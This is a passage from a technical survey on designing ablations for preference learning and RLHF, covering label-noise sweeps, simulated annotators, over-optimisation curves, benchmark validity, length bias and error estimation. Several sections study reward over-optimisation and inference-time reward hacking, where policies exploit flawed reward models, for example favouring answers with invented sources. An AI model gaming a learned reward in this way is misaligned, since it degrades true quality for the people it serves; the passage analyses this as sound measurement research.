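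The change in the gap is better established than the final order. If results vary between seeds as much with 30% added flips as with none, and independently across the six tasks, the standard error of a gap is about 1.7 points. RIME-offline's final lead of 2.8 points is then less than two standard errors, while the total change in the gap, 12.9 points, is more than five standard errors.

This crossing doesn't isolate the effect of the label filter, because RIME-offline also differs from PrefMMT in architecture. RIME-offline scores single moments, whereas PrefMMT uses the whole clip. Testing PrefMMT with RIME's filter would have separated the effect of the filter from that of the architecture.

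Yuan and colleagues suggest that PrefMoE resists noise because the gate sends mislabelled pairs to a general-purpose expert. This seems inconsistent with the design, since the gate receives only the clips, and randomly flipping a label doesn't change them. The benefit might instead come from combining several experts, much as averaging helps an ensemble. Four experts with fixed, equal weights would be a good control.

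Another of their sweeps varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of pairs the same. PrefMoE's score hardly changed while PrefMMT's fell, so the gap between them grew from negligible to substantial. The gate could plausibly help here, because annotators with different priorities may disagree about particular kinds of behaviour, and the gate can detect those kinds of behaviour in the clips.

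### Random flips and length-dependent flips

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduced GAPO, a training method related to DPO. For each batch, GAPO temporarily shifts the policy's weights in the direction that most reduces the average reward margin. The pairs whose margins shrink most then count for less in the update.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on human comparisons from the Anthropic HH dataset. In one sweep they flipped labels at random. In another they flipped them according to length, so that the labels increasingly favoured the shorter answer. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent:

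| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

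With random flips, GAPO's lead over DPO is 3.5, 3.3, 2.0, 4.3 and 2.8 points across the five noise levels. The gap is roughly constant, so these figures don't show that random noise reduces GAPO's accuracy less than DPO's. GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO is never more than 1 point. Differences of half a point mean little, because the table has one figure per cell and no measure of variation between seeds, and DPO's accuracy rises slightly between 10% and 20% flips.

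The length-dependent flips are much more damaging, and they change how the methods rank. Dr. DPO is 10.4 points ahead of DPO at a 10% flip rate and 7.1 points behind it at 40%. Its accuracy also drops below 50%. Random flips alone would not cause this on average, but a systematic bias can, because it can teach a model the wrong rule. GAPO holds up best at 20% and 30% but ties with DPO in accuracy at 40%. Cho and colleagues overlook this tie when they call GAPO the strongest method throughout.

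SimPO, not DPO, is the right baseline for isolating GAPO's new component, the shifted policy, because removing it from GAPO's loss leaves SimPO's loss. The researchers compared the two methods on a larger model, Mistral-7B, measuring how often a judge preferred its answers, with a correction for length. On the original labels, GAPO won 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%; with 20% of labels randomly flipped, these rates fell to 27.8% and 25.1%. The gap narrows from 3.6 points to 2.7, so the component improves the system in both conditions but doesn't make it less sensitive to noise.

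There is some direct evidence that GAPO tends to give mislabelled pairs less weight, as its designers intended. In a run with 20% of labels flipped, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth, though most of the pairs given low weights were still correctly labelled.

### Errors on close pairs and errors on obvious ones

Uniform flips hit an obvious choice as often as a near-tie. People make most of their mistakes on close calls, and a more realistic simulation draws each label with probability

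$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\tau}\right)$$

where a higher temperature $\tau$ means more mistakes. Suppose the score differences in a dataset are 0.2, 1 and 4, in equal numbers. At $\tau=2$, the label contradicts the scores in 48%, 38% and 12% of cases respectively, an average of 32%. Uniform flips at the same average rate would reverse 32% of the obvious pairs instead of 12%.

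Temperature noise also preserves the form of the Bradley–Terry model. It divides every score difference by $\tau$, so the differences still add up. The model can therefore still represent the noisy preferences exactly, though estimating the scores takes more data.

Errors on obvious pairs are especially harmful because Bradley–Terry predictions are very sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.999 and C to B with probability 0.99, and nobody has compared A with C. The score differences are 6.91 and 4.60, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability 0.91. If a program flips 1% of the labels, the recorded probabilities become 0.989 and 0.980, the score differences become 4.50 and 3.90, and the prediction drops to 0.65.

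The general formula for this sensitivity is

$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}\,(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}\,(1-p_{AB})}$$

The denominator approaches zero as $p_{AB}$ approaches 0 or 1, so a tiny change in $p_{AB}$ near either extreme can have a large effect on a pair that nobody has judged. Xu and Kankanhalli analysed this problem in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (ICLR 2025) and showed that Plackett–Luce models have it too. For datasets with many one-sided pairs, a sweep should therefore include a level of 1% or 2%. The effect is likely to be smaller in a real network, because regularisation and short training keep scores from becoming so extreme.

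*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests both uniform flips and flips concentrated on close cases, but the labels it flips are unusual. Annotators compare two preferences, each a pair of chosen and rejected answers, and say which is stronger. Training uses the reward margin of the weaker pair as a target for the stronger one, in place of the fixed $m$ in Llama 2. A flip swaps the roles of the two pairs but leaves the chosen and rejected answers in each pair unchanged, so the sweeps don't test ordinary label noise.

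The method has two variants. The "random" variant compares randomly drawn preferences, and the "iterative" variant compares each preference with a fixed number of weaker ones. With uniform flips of 10%, 30% and 50%, the win rates of both variants against plain DPO tended to fall. With temperature noise, they hardly changed:

| | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=2$ | $\tau=4$ | $\tau=8$ | $\tau=16$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
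| Iterative, accuracy | 80.6% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Random, accuracy | 67.2% | 68.4% | 69.3% | 68.3% | 69.5% |
| Iterative, win rate | 56% | 54% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| Random, win rate | 56% | 56% | 56% | 57% | 59% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and suggest that the noise has a regularising effect. But at $\tau=16$, the label is right only 58% of the time even when one preference is stronger by five points. If labels this close to random work as well as better ones, the labels may not have been contributing much in the first place, which would produce the same flat curve as robustness to noise.

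The sweep also has no noise-free level. In the paper's main experiment, with accurate labels and a model of the same size, the random variant had a win rate of 62.4% and an accuracy of 71.1%. If the set-ups are otherwise the same, it had already lost 6 points of win rate and 4 of accuracy at $\tau=1$, where the sweep starts.

### Biased and inconsistent annotators

For clips of robot behaviour, the best-known collection of simulated annotators is *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues. It starts from an ideal teacher who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward and modifies it in five ways:

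- a stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model and so errs mostly on close pairs;
- a mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate;
- a myopic teacher pays more attention to the end of a clip than to its beginning;
- a skipping teacher gives no answer if both clips are poor;
- an undecided teacher calls similar clips equal.

Each modification has its own setting, so researchers can sweep them separately. This is useful because the modifications call for different remedies. For instance, more labels will average out the random choices of a stochastic teacher but won't correct the bias of a myopic one. Skipping removes comparisons between poor clips, which a policy needs at the start of training.

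It is hard to learn much about noise by comparing an ideal condition with only one noisy condition. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports such a comparison for CurriPO, which trains policies for many users with different preferences. CurriPO uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others, while the baseline optimises each user's reward model separately. The outcome is the average satisfaction of 12 simulated users, with three seeds.

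| Task | Lead of CurriPO, ideal labels | Lead of CurriPO, B-Pref noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, one preference | 0.173 | 0.075 |
| HalfCheetah, two preferences | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| Hopper, one preference | 0.105 | 0.062 |
| Hopper, two preferences | 0.153 | 0.177 |

CurriPO is ahead of the baseline in every comparison, but label noise narrows its lead on two tasks and widens it on the others. Only the narrowing is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. On the Hopper task with one preference, the baseline did better with noisy labels (0.309) than with ideal ones (0.250). Testing intermediate noise levels would help show whether that effect is real.

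### Fewer comparisons

To test whether a component reduces the number of labels a model needs, a team can train the model with and without that component on smaller and smaller subsets of the comparisons. The team should draw several random subsets of each size and decide whether to reduce the number of training updates as the subsets shrink.

Experiments by Chittepu and colleagues show why this decision matters. They compared their random variant with a version of DPO that takes its target margins directly from ratings. On the full dataset of about 60,000 preferences, the random variant won 62.4% of comparisons against plain DPO, and the ratings-based version won 61.3%. On a subset of 7,500, the win rates were 71% and 60%. The random variant's advantage thus seems to grow from 1.1 points to 11 as data become scarce. The paper reports a 17-point gap on the small subset, but that figure comes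 from a version with more comparisons per preference than the one used on the full dataset.

However, the random variant trains on twice as many examples as its baselines, so it makes twice as many updates. The researchers controlled for this on the full dataset by giving the baselines a second pass, which lowered the win rate of the ratings-based version to 56.1%. They report no such control for the small subset. With 64 pairs per update, one pass through 7,500 preferences is only about 117 updates, so the baselines may have stopped too early.

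### Segment length and the assumed rule of choice

A sweep can also vary the length of the behaviour clips, or segments, that annotators compare. A longer segment gives annotators more context, but it can change the amount of label noise. If one segment earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, its total is higher by 1 over 10 steps and by 5 over 50. Simulated annotators that follow the Bradley–Terry rule would choose the better segment 73% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. Averaging the rewards over the segment, as Kim and Choi do in their reward models, removes this effect of length, though real annotators may find longer clips easier to judge.

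Segment length also affects how much the assumed rule of choice matters. In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the researchers compare two such rules. The standard rule uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

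$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. Both rules put their quantity into the logistic function, but with regret the lower value is preferred.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard rule predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the second has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret rule predicts a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, that people will choose the first.

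The two rules make the same prediction when both segments start in the same state and continue to the end of the episode, because the starting values cancel and the end values are zero. The choice of rule should therefore matter less as segments cover more of an episode, and a result for short segments may not hold for long ones. Knox and colleagues used segments of three actions in their main synthetic experiment and varied the length in further tests.

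That experiment used 100 randomly generated delivery tasks on a grid. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without random variation in the choices. But each model learned from labels it had generated itself, so the two systems differed in their training labels as well as their assumed rule. The result shows that people's choices would be more informative if they followed the regret rule, but not that they do follow it, or how much performance drops when the assumed rule is wrong. Measuring that drop would require also training each model on the other's labels, which would complete a two-by-two design.

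One reason for the difference is that a constant added to the reward of every step cancels out when segments of equal length are compared by partial return, so it can't be inferred from those comparisons. Yet the constant can determine whether an agent should head for the goal or avoid it to keep collecting points.

With human labels, both models learned from the same data. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on one delivery task. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When trained on small subsets, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. On the largest subsets, both models always did, so this measure could not separate them. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without them,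 so the comparison, if anything, favors partial return.

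## Choosing the outcome: pairwise accuracy or the behaviour of the trained policy

A component can matter for one outcome but not for another. Both choice rules that Knox and colleagues compared led to near-optimal policies with enough data, although one predicted people's choices better. Two reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy but lead to very different policies.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers cite an invented source, and a reward model gives these answers its highest scores. Only about 2% of random pairs of the policy's answers contain exactly one such answer, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the system samples $n$ answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. It therefore returns an answer with an invented source whenever the sample contains one, which has probability $1-0.99^n$. This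 is 4% at $n=4$, 15% at $n=16$, 47% at $n=64$ and 92% at $n=256$. A component that removed the flaw would barely change pairwise accuracy, but it would prevent most of the bad answers at $n=256$.

### What each outcome holds fixed

| Outcome | What stays fixed | What the preference model can change | Main cost per variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out pairwise accuracy | Prompts, answers, labels | The order of the two scores | Scoring each answer once |
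| Calibration | Prompts, answers, labels | The size of the score differences | The same |
| Reward-model benchmark | A public set of prompts, answers and labels | The order of the scores, sometimes their spacing | The same |
| Best-of-$n$ | The policy and its sampled answers | Which answer the system returns | Scoring $n$ answers per prompt and judging the chosen ones |
| Win rate of a trained policy | The starting policy, training prompts and judge | The answers themselves | A policy training run, new answers and judgements |

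A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, people should prefer the first answer in about 80% of the pairs for which it predicts 80%. Doubling every score changes the calibration but not the order of the answers, so the best-of-$n$ choice stays the same. It can still change a trained policy. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and doubling the scores has the same effect as halving that penalty. A component that only scales up the scores may therefore seem to improve the policy until the team retunes the penalty.

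Best-of-$n$ is a useful compromise because the team can sample one large pool of answers and reuse it for every reward model and every value of $n$. The team sorts the answers by learned score and averages their true quality, using the weights from the formula that Tang and colleagues applied to tuning budgets.

### Over-optimisation

As $n$ grows, the learned reward of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its true quality may level off and then fall. Over-optimisation is the point at which further optimisation raises the learned reward but lowers true quality. To find it, researchers increase $n$, or the distance a policy may move from its starting point, and plot the learned reward and true quality at each step.

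The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over answers from the new policy. For best-of-$n$, researchers use the formula

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.84 at $n=16$ and 5.93 at $n=1{,}024$. Distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the values of $n$ in a sweep should grow by a constant factor.

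The classic experiments come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every step would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models, and it also measured the quality of the optimised answers. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold score:

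$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

In an ablation, a component may lower $\beta$ at some cost in $\alpha$. Suppose an ensemble changes $\alpha$ from 1.00 to 0.85 and $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.15. The gains in true quality would be:

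| $n$ | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.18 |

A team that tested only $n=4$ would conclude that the ensemble slightly lowers quality. At $n=1{,}024$ the ensemble raises quality by 0.23, because quality peaks near $n=150$ with the single model and near $n=8{,}300$ with the ensemble.

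KL is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. A team should therefore compare variants at equal KL only within one method. In the same experiments, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning affected the gold score in much the same way as early stopping, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the hyperparameters.

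### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes win rates as a function of KL for DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

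In 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee, in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived a similar curve from theory and tested it on human ratings. If a system gives answers with higher learned scores exponentially more weight, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

$$\text{gain} = A\sqrt{\text{KL}}+B\,\text{KL}, \qquad A = \sqrt2\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

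where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ the learned score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. This is the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha=A$ and $\beta=-B$. $A$ depends on how well the scores correlate with the ratings, while $B$ also depends on the shape of the relation, including how good the highest-scoring answers are. Two reward models with the same correlation can therefore have different curves. The tests cover only the very beginning of the curve, up to a KL of 0.10, and even best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19. When Choi and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, it achieved about half of the predicted gain.

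The height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL. Beyond a certain KL, only more comparisons increase the gain, and they do so slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 11%.

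Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and values of $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ did slightly better, so the exact form is still uncertain. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or trained policies.

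The curve doesn't always have a peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns for best-of-$n$: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. They state that the curve can turn at most once, but this requires a further condition, because the curve can turn twice if true quality rises, falls and rises again as the learned score increases. A sweep over $n$ therefore needs more than two values.

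### Label noise and annotator variation in AlpacaFarm

A gold model that always labels pairs correctly leaves out human inconsistency. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how this omission affects over-optimisation. They built a simulator in which language models replace human annotators, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. To produce training labels, they used 13 simulated annotators, based on three OpenAI models with various prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels at random.

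Win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued with human labels, and the full simulator reproduced this. Win rates didn't fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. Yet the GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did, so agreement predicted poorly whether the simulator would show over-optimisation.

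To find out which part of the simulator mattered, the researchers trained reward models with and without each source of variation and raised $n$:

| | No added flips | 25% flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-4 annotator | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate eventually falls |
| Thirteen annotators | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate falls, with the strongest over-optimisation |

Random flips therefore caused most of the effect, and variation among the annotators added to it only when flips were present. In a further sweep over flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, over-optimisation appeared only at 25% and 35%, and was greater at 35%. The best $n$ was around 16, so an ablation that stopped there would not have shown the decline at larger $n$.

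A simple model shows why label noise lowers quality more under strong selection. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the learned score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error. The highest-scoring of $n$ answers then has expected true quality $\rho\,m_n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal values. If label noise lowers $\rho$ from 0.89 to 0.71, expected quality falls by $0.18\,m_n$, which grows with $n$.

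| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $m_n$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 3.25 |
| Quality lost to noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Errors in the scores make no difference if the system doesn't select answers by score. The more strongly it selects for high scores, the more it favours answers whose scores are too high.

But in this model true quality never falls, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the decline in AlpacaFarm must have another cause. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers one for questions with a correct answer. At large $n$, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have more of the extremely high scores. If the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, best-of-$n$ can select incorrect answers at large $n$ even though they score lower on average. Noisy labels might cause such scoring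 errors on unusual answers, but the AlpacaFarm ablation did not test this.

Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimisation, so it is not an independent estimate of human error. The rate at which over-optimisation appears probably depends on the amount of data, and their preference set covered only 10,000 instructions. Aouad and colleagues changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels and still saw peak quality rise with more comparisons, although the changed labels were mostly on close pairs.

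### How well benchmark accuracy predicts later results

If accuracy on a benchmark predicted the quality of the final policy, teams could compare reward models without training and evaluating a policy for each one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* for a new benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing yields 25% accuracy. The "Ties" subset contains questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct answers, which accuracy alone does not measure.

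The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same policy on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. This is high, but an ablation usually compares models that are much more alike than a random two of the 113. If the scatter around the trend is roughly normal and equally large everywhere, a model that leads by one standard deviation on the benchmark will also lead in best-of-16 about 89% of the time. With a lead of 0.2 standard deviations, this drops to 60%. (Variants of one system may share whatever causes the scatter, in which case the benchmark would order them more reliably.)

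Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same as the DPO policy. A component that raised the benchmark score from 50 to 68 might therefore have no visible effect on the policy.

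Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse when used in PPO. These models were built on a different base model from the policy's, or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Benchmark scores still predicted performance well in best-of-16 sampling. A team that changes its reward model's base model should therefore test the effect in policy training, even if accuracy has improved.

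The link can also be weak for best-of-$n$. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks that test whether reward models can predict the preferences of individual users. The benchmarks' rankings of reward models correlated only 0.09 to 0.26 with the best-of-$n$ rankings and 0.03 to 0.37 with the PPO rankings. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each ranking contained only six reward models, too few for a reliable estimate.

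### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate should be the central measure, and they support this with a proof. They ask what a measure of a policy must satisfy if it rests on preference data alone, and they set two conditions:

1. For one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the answer.
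2. For many prompts and answers, it must be the average of these values, weighted by how often each prompt, answer and opposing answer occurs.

Only one family of measures meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_0$ comes from a chosen opponent and $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Pairwise accuracy fails the second condition because it weights answers by their frequency in the test set, and the policy may rarely write those answers. The DPO loss also fails this condition. A policy can rank the recorded pairs better while shifting probability to bad answers that appear in none of them. This helps explain why validation loss was a poor guide to DPO settings.

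The proof leaves $h$ and the opponent open, and these choices can determine which variant comes out ahead. Suppose variant 1 wins with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while variant 2 wins with probability 0.99 on half of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. Variant 1 has the higher win rate, 60% against 59.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, which amounts to comparing average rewards under Bradley–Terry, variant 2 is far ahead, at 1.60 against 0.41.

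The argument is also about evaluating policies. It doesn't show that the win rate of a trained policy is a sensitive test of a preference model's components, and an experiment in the same paper gives reason for doubt. Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge model, relabelled two datasets with it and used the same judge to measure win rates. They then optimised policies either against a reward model trained on these labels or against the judge itself, which made no errors by definition. At $\beta=0.1$, with the log-odds as $h$, the results were:

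| Policy trained against | Anthropic HH | OpenAssistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward model | 69.4% | 66.7% |
| The judge itself | 50.3% | 53.7% |

The perfect preference model led to the worse policy on both datasets. Zhang and Ranganath attribute such results to difficulties in optimisation, since the final training loss predicted win rates better than the choice of preference model did. The judge's training signal was probably also noisier, because the judge compared each answer with one randomly drawn answer from the original model, whereas the reward model scored each answer alone. A team that looked only at the win rates could easily have blamed the preference model for a problem in policy training.

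Using the same judge for labels and evaluation also removes a difficulty that real studies face. In AlpacaFarm, the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as individual people did (66%). The judges' ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, so they are good enough to detect large differences. They are less reliable for small ones. When people judged, a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples won 44.3% of comparisons against a common opponent, and one fine-tuned on 52,000 won 40.7%. The simulated judges reversed the order, with win rates of 36.7% and 39.2%. Neither gap is much larger than its standard error of about 2.4 points.

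Human judgements cost $242 for each model in that study, and 1,000 simulated ones cost about $12, so it makes sense to use simulated judgements throughout a sweep and human ones at a few important points. The simulated judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues randomised the order.

### Response length

A judge's random errors mostly shrink a performance margin, but a systematic preference can create one. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and simulated judges 64%. Training on such preferences tends to make answers longer. The fine-tuned starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and best-of-16 selection raised the average to 570.

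Suppose a component has no effect on quality but makes the policy's answers longer. With it, the policy's answer is longer than the opponent's on 80% of prompts, compared with 50% without it. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 64% of the time, the win rates are

$$0.8\times0.64+0.2\times0.36 = 58.4\%, \qquad 0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.36 = 50\%$$

The component appears to add 8.4 points, all of which come from length.

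A length-controlled comparison estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. One way is to fit

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q+\gamma\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length, $\gamma$ is the judge's response to it and $q$ is the policy's remaining advantage. The controlled win rate is $\sigma(q)$. In the example, the judge's choices depend only on which answer is longer, so $q$ is zero with and without the component, and the 8.4 points disappear.

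The correction can also remove a real benefit. If a component leads the policy to include a necessary safety warning, the warning makes its answers both longer and better, and the model may assign part of that improvement to $\gamma$. The 64% is ambiguous for the same reason, since some of the longer answers were probably better. The plain win rate, the controlled win rate and the average lengths are best reported together. If the plain margin is 8 points and the controlled one is close to zero, the team can have people compare answers of similar length, or train both variants to the same average length.

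The over-optimisation sweep is still needed when training controls for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO with a length correction in its objective. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened.

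## Working out whether a margin exceeds run-to-run noise

A judge's preference for long answers distorts every run in the same way, but other influences vary between runs, so even two identical systems rarely get the same score. Before a team attributes a margin to a component, it needs to know how large a margin chance alone could produce.

### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes between repetitions | How to measure it |
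| --- | --- | --- |
| Training seed | The order of the training pairs, the initial weights of the scoring head | Train with several seeds |
| Hardware | The order in which processors add numbers, and therefore the rounding | Repeat a run with the same seed |
| Test items | Which pairs or prompts happen to be in the test | Calculate it from the differences between items |
| Sampled answers | Which answers the policy happens to write | Sample several answers per prompt |
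| Judge | The verdict on the same answers | Repeat the judgement |

Pairwise accuracy on a fixed set of labels depends on the seed, the hardware and the test items, while a policy's win rate depends on all five sources of noise.

Many papers report an error bar calculated from the number of test items. It estimates how much the score would change if the same trained model were tested on a new set of items, but it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were retrained. With a million test pairs, the error bar would be almost zero, but a second training run could still score a point higher.

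### The test-set calculation

Suppose the full system orders 76% of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly and the ablated system 74%. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ on $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or about 1.4 points here. If each system had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.4^2+1.4^2}$, or about 1.9 points, and the 2-point margin could easily be noise.

But both systems answered the same pairs, so the team can compare them pair by pair:

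| | Ablated system right | Ablated system wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system right | 700 | 60 |
| Full system wrong | 40 | 200 |

On 900 pairs the systems are both right or both wrong, so the whole margin comes from the 100 pairs on which they disagree. If $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of disagreement, the paired standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{100-0.4}}{1000} \approx 1.0 \text{ point}$$

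This is about half the unpaired figure, and the 95% interval for the margin now runs from about 0 to 4 points. The result is still borderline, because if every disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur 5.7% of the time.

The paired analysis removes variation that the systems share, such as some pairs being hard for both, but it treats the two trained models as fixed and so doesn't account for variation between training runs. Two copies of the same system trained with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, and one copy could easily be right in 60 of 100 disagreements.

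### Several pairs from one prompt

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a prompt often aren't, because a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. If each prompt supplies $m$ pairs and the differences between the systems have a correlation of $\rho$ within a prompt, the variance grows by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 1,000 pairs carry as much information as 526 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. InstructGPT's annotators produced up to 36 pairs per prompt. At that maximum and the same correlation, 1,000 pairs would be equivalent to only 87 independent ones.

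The team doesn't have to estimate $\rho$. It can score each pair +1 if only the full system is right, −1 if only the ablated system is right and 0 otherwise, and then add up the scores within each prompt. With $D_j$ as the total for prompt $j$, $m_j$ as its number of pairs and $\bar d$ as the average score over all pairs,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_j (D_j-m_j\bar d)^2}$$

This works well when there are many prompts, and poorly when there are only ten or twenty.

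### Sampled answers and repeated judgements

A win rate has more sources of noise, and extra judgements reduce only some of them. Let $V_p$ be the variance between prompts, $V_a$ the variance between answers to the same prompt and $V_j$ the variance between judgements of the same answer. With $P$ prompts, $k$ answers per prompt and $q$ judgements per answer, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(V_p+\frac{V_a}{k}+\frac{V_j}{kq}\right)$$

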